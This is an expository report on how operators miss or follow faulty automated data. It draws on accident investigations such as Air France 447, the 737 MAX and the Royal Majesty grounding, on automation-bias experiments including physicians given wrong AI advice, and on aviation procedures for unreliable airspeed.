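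Other instruments seemed to confirm their view. They expected an ordinary leak to lower the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the system under pressure, but this leak was at the top of the tank, so the level rose. Their training had stressed the danger of filling the tank completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically. A high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve was a listed sign that the valve was open, but the valve had been leaking for some time and the operators were used to high readings there. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the early minutes, but none indicated that the valve was open. A supervisor who arrived during the emergency had a backup valve closed, which ended the leak, but the core was already badly damaged.

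President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, reported that October. It concluded that operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, and it attributed those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier events. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer saw the danger, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Much of the commission's advice concerned the regulator, but the commission also called for accredited training and for control-room instruments that would help operators diagnose a fault.

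The *Royal Majesty* had false information about its position. Within about an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed, and did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. It chirped briefly and added "DR" in small letters to its screen. The autopilot was not programmed to recognise this change and kept steering by the estimated positions as if they were satellite fixes.

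About 34 hours after departure the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles off course, without injuring anyone. The officers had regularly plotted positions, but took them from the same receiver. A separate radio-navigation system, Loran-C, was working on the bridge and would have revealed the error. On the last evening the chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected one, but it was a different buoy. The second officer did not find the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it. He also did not act when lookouts reported unexpected lights and then discoloured water ahead.

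In its 1997 report on the grounding, the US National Transportation Safety Board listed the watch officers' over-reliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also cited the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge equipment, the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. The board criticised international standards for training and equipment. Its recommendations included better training in automated bridges and clearer warning when a receiver loses its satellite signal.

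### How the reports divide responsibility

Investigators found design weaknesses in all five cases, and none accepted operator error as a complete explanation. They differed in how they treated the operators' role. The Kemeny commission and the *Royal Majesty* investigators began with the operators' mistakes and then widened the inquiry. BEA described the crew's actions in sequence and listed the reasons separately. SHK left the pilots out of its main cause, and NTSB examined the assumptions made about pilots in general.

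Five selected cases cannot establish a trend, although in date order the explanations seem to move steadily away from blaming operators. The accidents differed, and a second officer who reports a buoy he has not seen is easier to fault than a captain who responds within a second to a convincing display. The investigations also had different purposes, and people reviewing certification will mainly find problems in certification.

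The more useful similarity is that the organisations had expected crews to recognise the fault and apply a known response, which is why they rated both airspeed loss and MCAS activation "major". BEA found that this expectation had not held for airspeed loss in the Air France 447 accident. Test pilots from the European regulator later tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. Their result deserves less weight than it may appear to because, unlike the Air France 447 crew, they already knew what the fault was.

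Training and procedures can both become weak defences when an organisation counts them as in place without checking how people use them. Air France had a procedure for doubtful airspeed, and West Air Sweden's pilots had practised the procedure for mismatched displays. Incident reports would have exposed the weakness at Air France, and a comparison of the simulator with the aircraft would have exposed it at West Air Sweden, but nobody was required to look for this evidence.

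### "The crew failed to follow the procedure"

In most of these cases, operators had a suitable response available but did not start or complete it. That alone does not show whether they could have known that it applied. A procedure has an entry condition, the sign or combination of signs on which the operator should start it, and in each case something obscured that condition.

| Case | Response that was needed | What obscured the sign to start it | Time available |
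|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Doubtful-airspeed procedure | No message named the airspeed, and other messages filled the screen | Under a minute before the aircraft left its flight envelope |
| West Air Sweden 294 | Comparison of the attitude displays | Both displays removed the caution | 17 seconds before overspeed |
| 737 MAX | Runaway-stabiliser procedure | The movement stopped and restarted, amid stall, speed and altitude alerts | Several minutes |
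| Three Mile Island | Closing the backup valve | The light showed power, and a high pipe temperature seemed normal | More than two hours |
| *Royal Majesty* | Position check with another source | A small "DR" on one screen | About 34 hours |

The argument is strongest for West Air Sweden. The captain was flying, and the caution disappeared from his display within about three seconds, hardly long enough to read and think about. It stayed on the first officer's display for about 11 seconds, so he had a better chance of noticing it, but the captain was pushing the nose down for most of that time. The argument also fits the first 737 MAX accident well. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS moved the nose down in bursts and stopped when the pilots used their trim switches, which could look like a fault they had corrected.

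The lack of a dedicated message for unreliable speeds explains less about Air France 447 than it first appears to. The pilots said aloud that they had lost their speeds, and the procedure they needed was the one for doubtful speeds, so a message would have repeated what they already knew. It might still have helped by replacing a confusing list of consequences and pointing to a checklist, and BEA was suitably cautious in asking regulators only to study the idea. But the pilots did not connect the fault they had named with a response they had rarely practised, and a clearer condition for starting the procedure would only partly fix that. BEA's report is not wholly consistent on this point, because BEA records that both pilots identified the loss of speed information but elsewhere judges that they probably never understood that this was their only problem.

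The 737 MAX flights also show that crews can sometimes find the right response despite a poor entry condition. On the flight before its accident, the Lion Air aircraft had the same sensor fault but a different crew. The captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down, used the cutout switches to stop the trim motor, returned them to normal, saw the problem return, and cut the motor out again. The crew completed three checklists and flew on to their destination using manual trim. This proves that recovery was possible, but not that an ordinary crew could be relied on to manage it, because the captain left the motor off only after several nose-down movements and after turning it back on once.

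A better description of the signs does not guarantee success either. Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered the flight manual revised to describe the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and add an instruction to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. In the Ethiopian accident four months later, the crew identified the cutout switches but went wrong at a later step, with the aircraft out of trim and heavy forces on the controls.

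The defence mostly fails for the *Royal Majesty*, because the officers didn't need an entry condition to find the error. An hourly comparison with Loran-C, made whether or not anything looked wrong, would have exposed it on the first day. In other systems too, silent failures last longest when operators cross-check only after becoming suspicious.

Hindsight makes all these judgements harder to get right. Readers of an accident report can study the two West Air Sweden displays side by side, with the faulty one labelled, but the captain had about three seconds and was looking at one of them. At Three Mile Island, the hot pipe seems conclusive to anyone who knows the valve was open, but it was weak evidence to people who had seen high temperatures there for weeks.

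Investigators can limit the effect by asking whether other people in the same position did the same thing. BEA did this for the first, brief stall warning on Air France 447. Other crews with airspeed faults in cruise had also tended to dismiss such warnings as spurious, so BEA concluded that another crew might well have ignored this one. The comparison covers only how crews responded to a brief warning in level flight, when ignoring it usually did no harm. It does not explain the steep climb that took the aircraft out of its flight envelope.

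Hindsight can also distort arguments that defend the operators. Once investigators know the cause, they can easily design a message that would have revealed it and conclude that its absence caused the accident. That claim needs testing with crews who do not know the cause, as does the claim that a competent crew would have coped.

### What has followed since

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal took a much less divided view of Air France 447 than the investigators had. It convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies three years earlier, according to Reuters' *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case*. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal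 to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, and pointed out that the judgment went against the public prosecutors' submissions.

According to the NTSB, the file on the recommendation for a dedicated warning after Air France 447 was closed in February 2019, with the response graded "partially adequate". The FAA required new software, revised procedures and simulator training before it let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. More broadly, the American investigators recommended changes to certification, and in December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times.

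## How often do people notice that an automated aid is wrong?

Accident files show how some crews missed false data, but not how many other crews would have caught it. Experimenters can measure that because they choose the error, decide who sees it and keep a comparison group. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1990s, and several teams have recently studied physicians who received wrong advice from AI systems. When the advice was wrong, people agreed with it between a quarter and four-fifths of the time. The range is wide partly because some errors were more convincing than others, and partly because researchers counted different things.

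Researchers call it complacency when people check an aid too little because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers did for 34 hours. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong instruction even though other information contradicts it, for example by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning.

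### The founding experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people watch an automated system for failures. When this was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in the automation's reliability made no difference. They did worse when they had other work at the same time, which the researchers presented as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Operators nearly always have other work, so a test in which they only look for faults will overestimate how well they find them.

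Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half with only the instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better than those who had it.

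*Automation*, Skitka's report on this research, attributes the omission errors to the aid because both groups faced the same events, so general carelessness would have shown up in both. According to the report, the aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. An organisation that measured only ordinary performance would see this improvement but not the omission errors.

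Professional pilots made the same kinds of error as students on a simple simulator, who have little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so an operator's own account of what he checked is weak evidence. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but that result came from a later analysis and may only show that careful people feel responsible.

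In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid did not report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directives (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains both problems largely through attention. A busy operator gives less attention to whatever a reliable aid covers, which is sensible until the aid fails. An operator who never looks at the raw instruments makes an omission error. A commission error can happen when the operator checks only some of the instruments, discounts a reading that disagrees with the aid, or looks straight at that reading without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in both experts and novices,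 and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments are in medicine, probably because a written case or an X-ray with a known diagnosis is easy to pair with a wrong answer. Few comparable trials involve control-room staff.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the largest effects, from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the two figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Even the most experienced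 group managed only 45.5% with wrong suggestions, against 82.3% with right ones.

Those percentages should not be applied directly to a hospital. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which is more than a clinic would probably tolerate. It is hard to say which way this biases the result, because frequent errors also give readers more chances to become suspicious.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six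 cases.

Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages understate the effect, because half the cases in the flawed set contained no planted error. If the whole 14-point loss came from the three altered cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the loss on the altered cases was closer to 40 points among those who consulted it.

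The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It was also small, with results for 44 participants. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrolment of 50.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI advice.

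It is less clear that automation itself misleads physicians. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist. Some of what these studies call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary habit of deferring to a colleague. This explains omission errors less well, because in those cases the aid gives no advice to defer to.

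### What the percentages count

A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated diagnoses, but in some consultations the researchers hid its suggestions from the physician.

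When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. Roughly two-thirds of the matches that look like deference would therefore have happened anyway, because people and software both get difficult cases wrong. The remaining difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19), so the data are consistent with both no effect and a large one. One author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

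Dividing by the wrong total can also make the problem look tiny. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read slides with and without AI, and the AI's errors arose naturally. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

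These figures help estimate overall harm, but they are a poor measure of how often pathologists noticed an error, because the total includes all the observations in which the AI was right. If 32 observations are 0.6% of the total, the total is about 5,300. If the AI had been wrong in 1% of those, the 12 cases would be almost a quarter of its errors, while at 5% they would be fewer than one in 20.

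### Calibrated trust

An operator's trust is calibrated when reliance follows the aid's actual reliability in the case at hand. Matching the aid's average reliability is a much weaker achievement. Let r be the share of cases in which the aid is right, a the share of its right advice that the operator follows, and b the share of its wrong advice that the operator follows. The overall rate of following is then:

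F = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose an aid is right in 95% of 2,000 cases, so it gives 1,900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones. Three operators could each follow 1,900 recommendations:

| Operator | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Overall rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 95% at random | 1,805 | 95 | 95% | 5 |
| Partly selective | 1,840 | 60 | 95% | 40 |
| Fully calibrated | 1,900 | 0 | 95% | 100 |

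Logging how often staff accept the aid's advice would not distinguish these operators. Asking people how much they trust the aid has a similar weakness. Wang and Pinto (2023) note in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that trust and vigilance are hard to define precisely or measure directly.

Average accuracy can mislead in the same way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical texts. They rated whether each cited text supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA.

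In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only eight of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. The 17 right answers they abandoned were about 2% of all decisions, far too few to cancel the average gain.

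The physicians had some reason to trust the citations. On questions that three of them rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time when a majority did not. Relying on apparent support usually worked, but not in the cases where the physicians most needed to notice an error.

The 34.8% is a rough estimate, because it rests on only 23 decisions and CORA's errors occurred naturally. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the citations, so cause and effect could partly be reversed. A physician who already doubted his answer might have been more inclined to see support for a different one.

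An aid could be wrong often and still raise average accuracy, so a positive average effect is a low standard. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects held at any error rate, the AI would raise average accuracy whenever it was right in more than 4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8), or about 26%, of cases. Students gained 13.0 points from right feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, so their threshold was about 42%. These thresholds are rough, because in practice people would probably stop listening to an aid that was wrong most of the time.

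Relying too little on an automated aid also causes errors. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the oesophagus, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it. A measure that only makes people more suspicious could therefore reduce errors from over-reliance but add errors from under-reliance.

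### Explanations, confidence displays and warnings

Designers often hope that an explanation will let the operator spot a bad recommendation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

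| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, while neither of the other formats significantly improved accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

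The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning compares well with the list of five, which seems to have made wrong answers more persuasive. But it made radiologists no better at rejecting wrong answers than a bare diagnosis did. It still had an advantage over the bare diagnosis, possibly in part because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, so the groups did not face the same errors. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning brought no significant benefit. They fairly point out that this check also removes the cases where the format could make the most difference.

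*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and explanations drawn on the image did not eliminate the effect. This is unsurprising if the explanation comes from the same faulty system as the answer, because it is then no more independent of the answer than Birgenair's autopilot was of the captain's airspeed display. An explanation can still help if the operator can check what it claims against the patient or the original image.

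One trial of confidence displays had encouraging results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted significant errors into the advice for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

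The trial did not test the cues separately, but the case-by-case rating is the more plausible cause. A benchmark score is the same for every case, so it cannot show which recommendation is bad. The rating is a cross-check against other models, so its value depends on how independent the models are. Here the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. Models may well share natural errors, in which case the light could be green beside a wrong answer. The result therefore needs repeating with errors the model makes itself.

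Other researchers have recommended confidence displays without testing them. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance could lead to clinically important errors and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable. It suggested adding confidence measurements. According to the paper, measuring their effect on pathologists' training would take a dedicated long-term study.

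General warnings have worked poorly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Such a warning gives clinicians equal reason to doubt every case, and nobody can recheck every case in full. The physicians in Pakistan had received something much more thorough than a warning, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

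### What counts as an automation failure?

Nearly all these experiments use the same kind of fault. The aid gives one wrong answer, or misses one event, while everything else works and the correct evidence is available. Skraaning and Jamieson, in "The failure to grasp automation failure", argue that researchers have defined failure too simply. Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, sets out their alternative, which has four categories:

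- **Elementary failures:** a single component does not do its job.
- **Systemic failures:** several components interact and the trouble spreads.
- **Interaction breakdowns:** the design does not fit what people can do or expect.
- **Human and organisational slips:** people misunderstand the system, or their organisation lets them misuse it.

Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501 falls in the last category. In response to a series of spurious warnings, its captain reset a flight computer in the air. This disconnected the autopilot and left the crew to fly manually in a situation they were unprepared for.

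The 737 MAX accidents also show why the definition of automation failure matters. MCAS worked as designed but acted on a false sensor measurement, so a participant asked whether "the automation" had failed would struggle to answer. Boeing's simulator test left out the sensor fault, which is the mistake that Skraaning and Jamieson criticise.

A physician with 75 minutes and six written cases also faces no handovers or emergencies. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that operators' unsafe actions clustered around these situations.

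There are still good reasons to use controlled tasks. Skitka could attribute omission errors to the aid because people without it faced identical events, and Cusacovich and colleagues could distinguish influence from coincidence because they hid the suggestions. Investigators can't rerun an accident without the automation. Simple failures also happen outside the laboratory, as the loose cable on the *Royal Majesty* showed. If the definition of "failure" included organisational slips, it would cover so many accidents that researchers could hardly count how often people notice one.

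The criticism applies more to the percentages than to the comparisons. If radiologists accept more errors when given a list of five diagnoses than when given a single one, that is a reason to avoid the list, even though the exact rates would differ in a busy hospital. But a 65% success rate among physicians reading short questions does not predict how well a crew would do with contradictory alarms sounding. To estimate that, researchers would have to put the false measurement into a realistic simulator, let its effects spread, and have the crew do their usual work at the same time.

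## What should a procedure for suspect data tell the operator to do?

An operator who suspects the data usually does not yet know which data are wrong. The procedure should therefore start with a safe action that does not depend on knowing, and leave the diagnosis until later. Airlines have developed this approach in most detail for unreliable airspeed, and nuclear plants adopted a similar one after Three Mile Island.

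### The unreliable-speed procedure

Barthe's *Unreliable Speed*, a 2007 article in Airbus's safety magazine, sets out the order of the steps for the A320, A330 and A340. ATSB's *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022) describes in detail the version that Malaysia Airlines used in 2018.

The crew starts the procedure if they have any doubt about airspeed, or if they get an alert that one of the three air data units has failed or disagrees with the others. Barthe lists signs that should raise doubt, including speeds that differ between displays, a speed that does not fit the aircraft's pitch and thrust, and a stall or overspeed warning that contradicts a displayed speed. She adds that no single rule identifies every false reading. The pilot who notices the problem calls "unreliable speed" so both pilots know which procedure they are following.

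The crew then judges whether the flight is safe as it stands. Under Airbus's guidance it is not if the pilots have lost track of the situation, if pitch and thrust are wrong for the conditions, or if the aircraft is doing something they did not expect. In any of these cases they carry out the memory items, the steps they do at once without opening a checklist. They disconnect the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight directors, all of which may be using the false speed, and set fixed values:

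| Position of the aircraft | Pitch | Thrust |
|---|---|---|
| Just after take-off, up to about 1,500 feet | 15° nose up | Maximum |
| From there to 10,000 feet | 10° nose up | Climb |
| Above 10,000 feet | 5° nose up | Climb |

The pilots leave the flaps alone unless fully extended, and retract the landing gear and speedbrakes. Once the aircraft is high enough to clear the terrain, they level off and look for the fault. If they can identify the faulty air data unit, they continue with the others. If they cannot, or if every unit is wrong, they fly to a landing without airspeed readings. Some Airbus aircraft have a back-up speed scale that uses angle of attack to show a green band of safe speeds. On other Airbus aircraft, the pilots use printed tables of pitch and thrust for each phase of flight.

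### Why the diagnosis comes second

At a given weight, altitude and flap setting, a particular combination of pitch and thrust settles an aircraft at roughly one speed. According to Aviation Week's *A Flight With Unreliable Airspeed, Part 2*, an A320 of middling weight below 24,000 feet, with flaps and landing gear retracted, flies level at 250 knots with a pitch of 2.1° and an engine fan speed of 60.7%. The pilot reads pitch from inertial sensors and fan speed from the engine, so neither value depends on the pitot probes. The method would not have helped West Air Sweden's captain, whose pitch reading was false.

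The memory items are a cruder version of the same idea. Crews can apply their settings without a table, and Airbus intends them only for a limited time. They also make diagnosis easier, because a crew in level flight at a known pitch and thrust knows roughly what the airspeed should be and can see which display is closest to it.

The same article describes a pilot who had no such settings to return to. He was flying a small twin-engined Cessna in icing conditions when his indicated airspeed fell, probably because the pitot heater was off. He added power and the aircraft climbed, then reduced it and the aircraft descended. The swings in altitude grew until he lost control.

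A crew that diagnoses first may also switch off the wrong source. Barthe warns pilots not to reject a suspect unit by instinct, because the units that agree may be the faulty ones. If two probes are blocked in the same way, the A330's computers will reject the correct unit because it disagrees with the other two. On aircraft without the back-up scale, Barthe tells crews who have to fly by the tables to switch off two units, leave the third on to keep the stall warning, and ignore its airspeed.

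### How the procedure developed

The advice to rely on pitch goes back at least to 1974, when a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 climbed out of New York with its pitot heating off. BEA recounts that the crew saw an indicated airspeed of 405 knots and a climb of 6,500 feet per minute, mistook the stick shaker for a high-speed vibration, and tried to slow down. The aircraft stalled near 24,800 feet. The NTSB then recommended a bulletin stressing that pilots should use pitch attitude when airspeed instruments are unreliable.

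BEA also traced how the A320 procedure changed in the manuals of Airbus and Air France:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 1998 | Air France has the procedure in its main manual but not in the quick reference handbook |
| December 1999 | Air France separates immediate actions from those to take once the flight is stable |
| June 2002 | Airbus moves the procedure from "Miscellaneous" to "Navigation", describes the symptoms, and explains when to use it and when to use a separate check of the air data units |
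| October 2002 | Air France adds its own rule for choosing between the two procedures |
| June 2004 | An Airbus bulletin lists possible symptoms, including a false stall warning |

Separating immediate actions from later ones was the most important of these changes, because it let a pilot act before working out the fault. Needing a rule to choose between two procedures was a weakness, because the choice required some diagnosis. By 2007 Barthe was describing the two as one procedure.

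A new version of a procedure helps only the pilots who learn it, and pilots' habits change more slowly than manuals. The co-pilot in the left seat of Air France 447 had qualified on the A320 in November 1998, 13 months before his airline introduced the separation, though BEA did not say that this affected him.

Eight days after that accident, Europe's aviation regulator issued an advisory bulletin reminding airlines of the order of the steps. EASA's *Unreliable Airspeed indication* (2009) recommended that crews be able to detect the fault, take immediate and conservative actions to keep control, and then continue to a safe landing.

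The order was still not clear to everyone. BEA's *Accident survenu le 1er juin 2009 à l'Airbus A330-203 immatriculé F-GZCP* (2012), a short note in French, reports that the industry expected pilots to keep control first, diagnose second, and apply the procedure's pitch and thrust only after the diagnosis, and only if necessary. That puts the diagnosis ahead of the settings that are supposed to give the crew time for it. In Barthe's version, doubt alone is enough reason to apply them.

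### Sunwing 531

Take-off is the hardest test of an entry condition, because the crew has only seconds to recognise the sign before it is too late to stop. To stay on the runway, they must begin stopping by the time the aircraft reaches its decision speed, V₁.

On 13 March 2011 a Sunwing Airlines Boeing 737-800 took off from Toronto with 196 people on board and a fault in its right-hand airspeed system. TSB's *Erroneous Air Data Indications*, by the Canadian accident investigators, reconstructs the take-off. When the captain called 80 knots, the first officer, who was flying, saw a lower speed and assumed the call was early. Two seconds later the automatic throttle disconnected, and the captain attended to that. Fifteen seconds after the 80-knot call, as a recorded voice announced V₁, the first officer noticed that his airspeed was low and that an "AIRSPEED DISAGREE" alert was showing. He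 handed control to the captain, who continued the take-off.

A few hundred feet up, the stick shaker gave a false stall warning and the flight director wrongly showed a command to put the nose five degrees below the horizon. The captain could see the horizon outside and kept the nose 12 to 15 degrees up. Once the aircraft was safely climbing, the crew read the checklist and worked out that the right-hand airspeed was wrong by comparing it with the left-hand and standby displays, the groundspeed, and the pitch expected at that power.

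The cross-check was good, but the captain had made the aircraft safe without help from the checklist. TSB found that the checklist contained no instruction to disconnect the autopilot or change the master flight director, and no warning that false airspeed could come with false stall warnings or steering commands. The crew left the right-hand flight director selected as master, although it was using the faulty data. TSB could not explain the nose-down command, since the recorder showed the captain's flight computer commanding a climb. TSB judged that following such guidance in bad weather could have been very dangerous.

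### Brisbane, 2018

At Brisbane on 18 July 2018, an engineer put covers on all three pitot probes of a Malaysia Airlines A330 to keep wasps out, and nobody removed them before departure. The aircraft's systems recognised the fault early in the take-off:

| Seconds after the first sign | Groundspeed (kt) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | A red flag replaces the airspeed on both main displays |
| 2 | 57 | The captain quietly says "speed, speed" |
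| 12 | 100 | The captain calls 100 knots, and the first officer notices the flag |
| 24 | 142 | The first officer suggests switching to the third air data unit |
| 27 | 153 | V₁ |
| 30 | 162 | The first officer starts to raise the nose |

The captain saw the problem almost at once but did not state it clearly, and the first officer, who was flying, did not respond. The 100-knot check is meant to compare the two pilots' airspeeds, but neither pilot had an airspeed reading. The captain probably made the call from groundspeed, which kept the routine going but defeated the purpose of the check.

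The check did alert the first officer, but at the speed where the advice on stopping changes. Below 100 knots, Airbus expects the captain to consider stopping for an airspeed fault. Above that speed, the captain should be "go-minded" and stop only for a few serious failures. Boeing's advice changes in the same way at 80 knots, the speed of Sunwing's check. Each crew's check could therefore reveal the fault just as the advice shifted towards continuing. The first officer at Brisbane later said he had not known whether to reject a take-off for unreliable airspeed.

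Once airborne, the crew reversed the order of the procedure. Nobody called "unreliable speed" or carried out the memory items as written. The first officer held about 13 degrees of pitch and slightly less than maximum thrust, which was close enough to keep the aircraft well clear of a stall. At about 600 feet the crew switched the air data source, and at 1,000 feet they began dealing with an automatic thrust message. The first officer asked for the unreliable-speed procedure at around 3,800 feet, and the crew started it at about 7,000.

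From then on, the procedure worked well for the pilots. They levelled off near 11,000 feet, tried each air data source in turn and concluded that all three were wrong. Before switching off all three, which they could not undo in flight, they exchanged roles so that each pilot had checked the decision. Switching off the sources brought up the back-up speed scale, and they flew back to Brisbane using it and groundspeeds from the controller.

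Airbus has since told crews to watch airspeed from the start of the take-off and to be ready to stop if it is unreliable. According to ATSB, there is still no guidance for a fault that the crew detects after 100 knots. Airbus and BEA saw no need for any, because every significant fault Airbus knew of was visible before that speed. ATSB accepted this approach on the understanding that crews would learn to detect the fault in time. Relying on crews to do so remains a weak point, because at Brisbane the flag appeared at 50 knots, and at 118 knots the pilots were still trying to agree on what it meant.

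### Aeroperú 603 and the false cross-check

Aeroperú 603, the 757 with tape over its static ports, left Lima for Santiago on the night of 2 October 1996. The crew saw at once that their speeds and altitudes were wrong, declared an emergency and tried to return. Over the sea in the dark, they checked their altimeter against the altitude the controller gave them, but that altitude came from their own aircraft.

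The aircraft's computer sent the same false altitude to the pilots' displays and to the transponder, which transmitted it to the controller's screen. The altimeter still showed about 9,700 feet when the aircraft hit the water, and all 70 people on board died.

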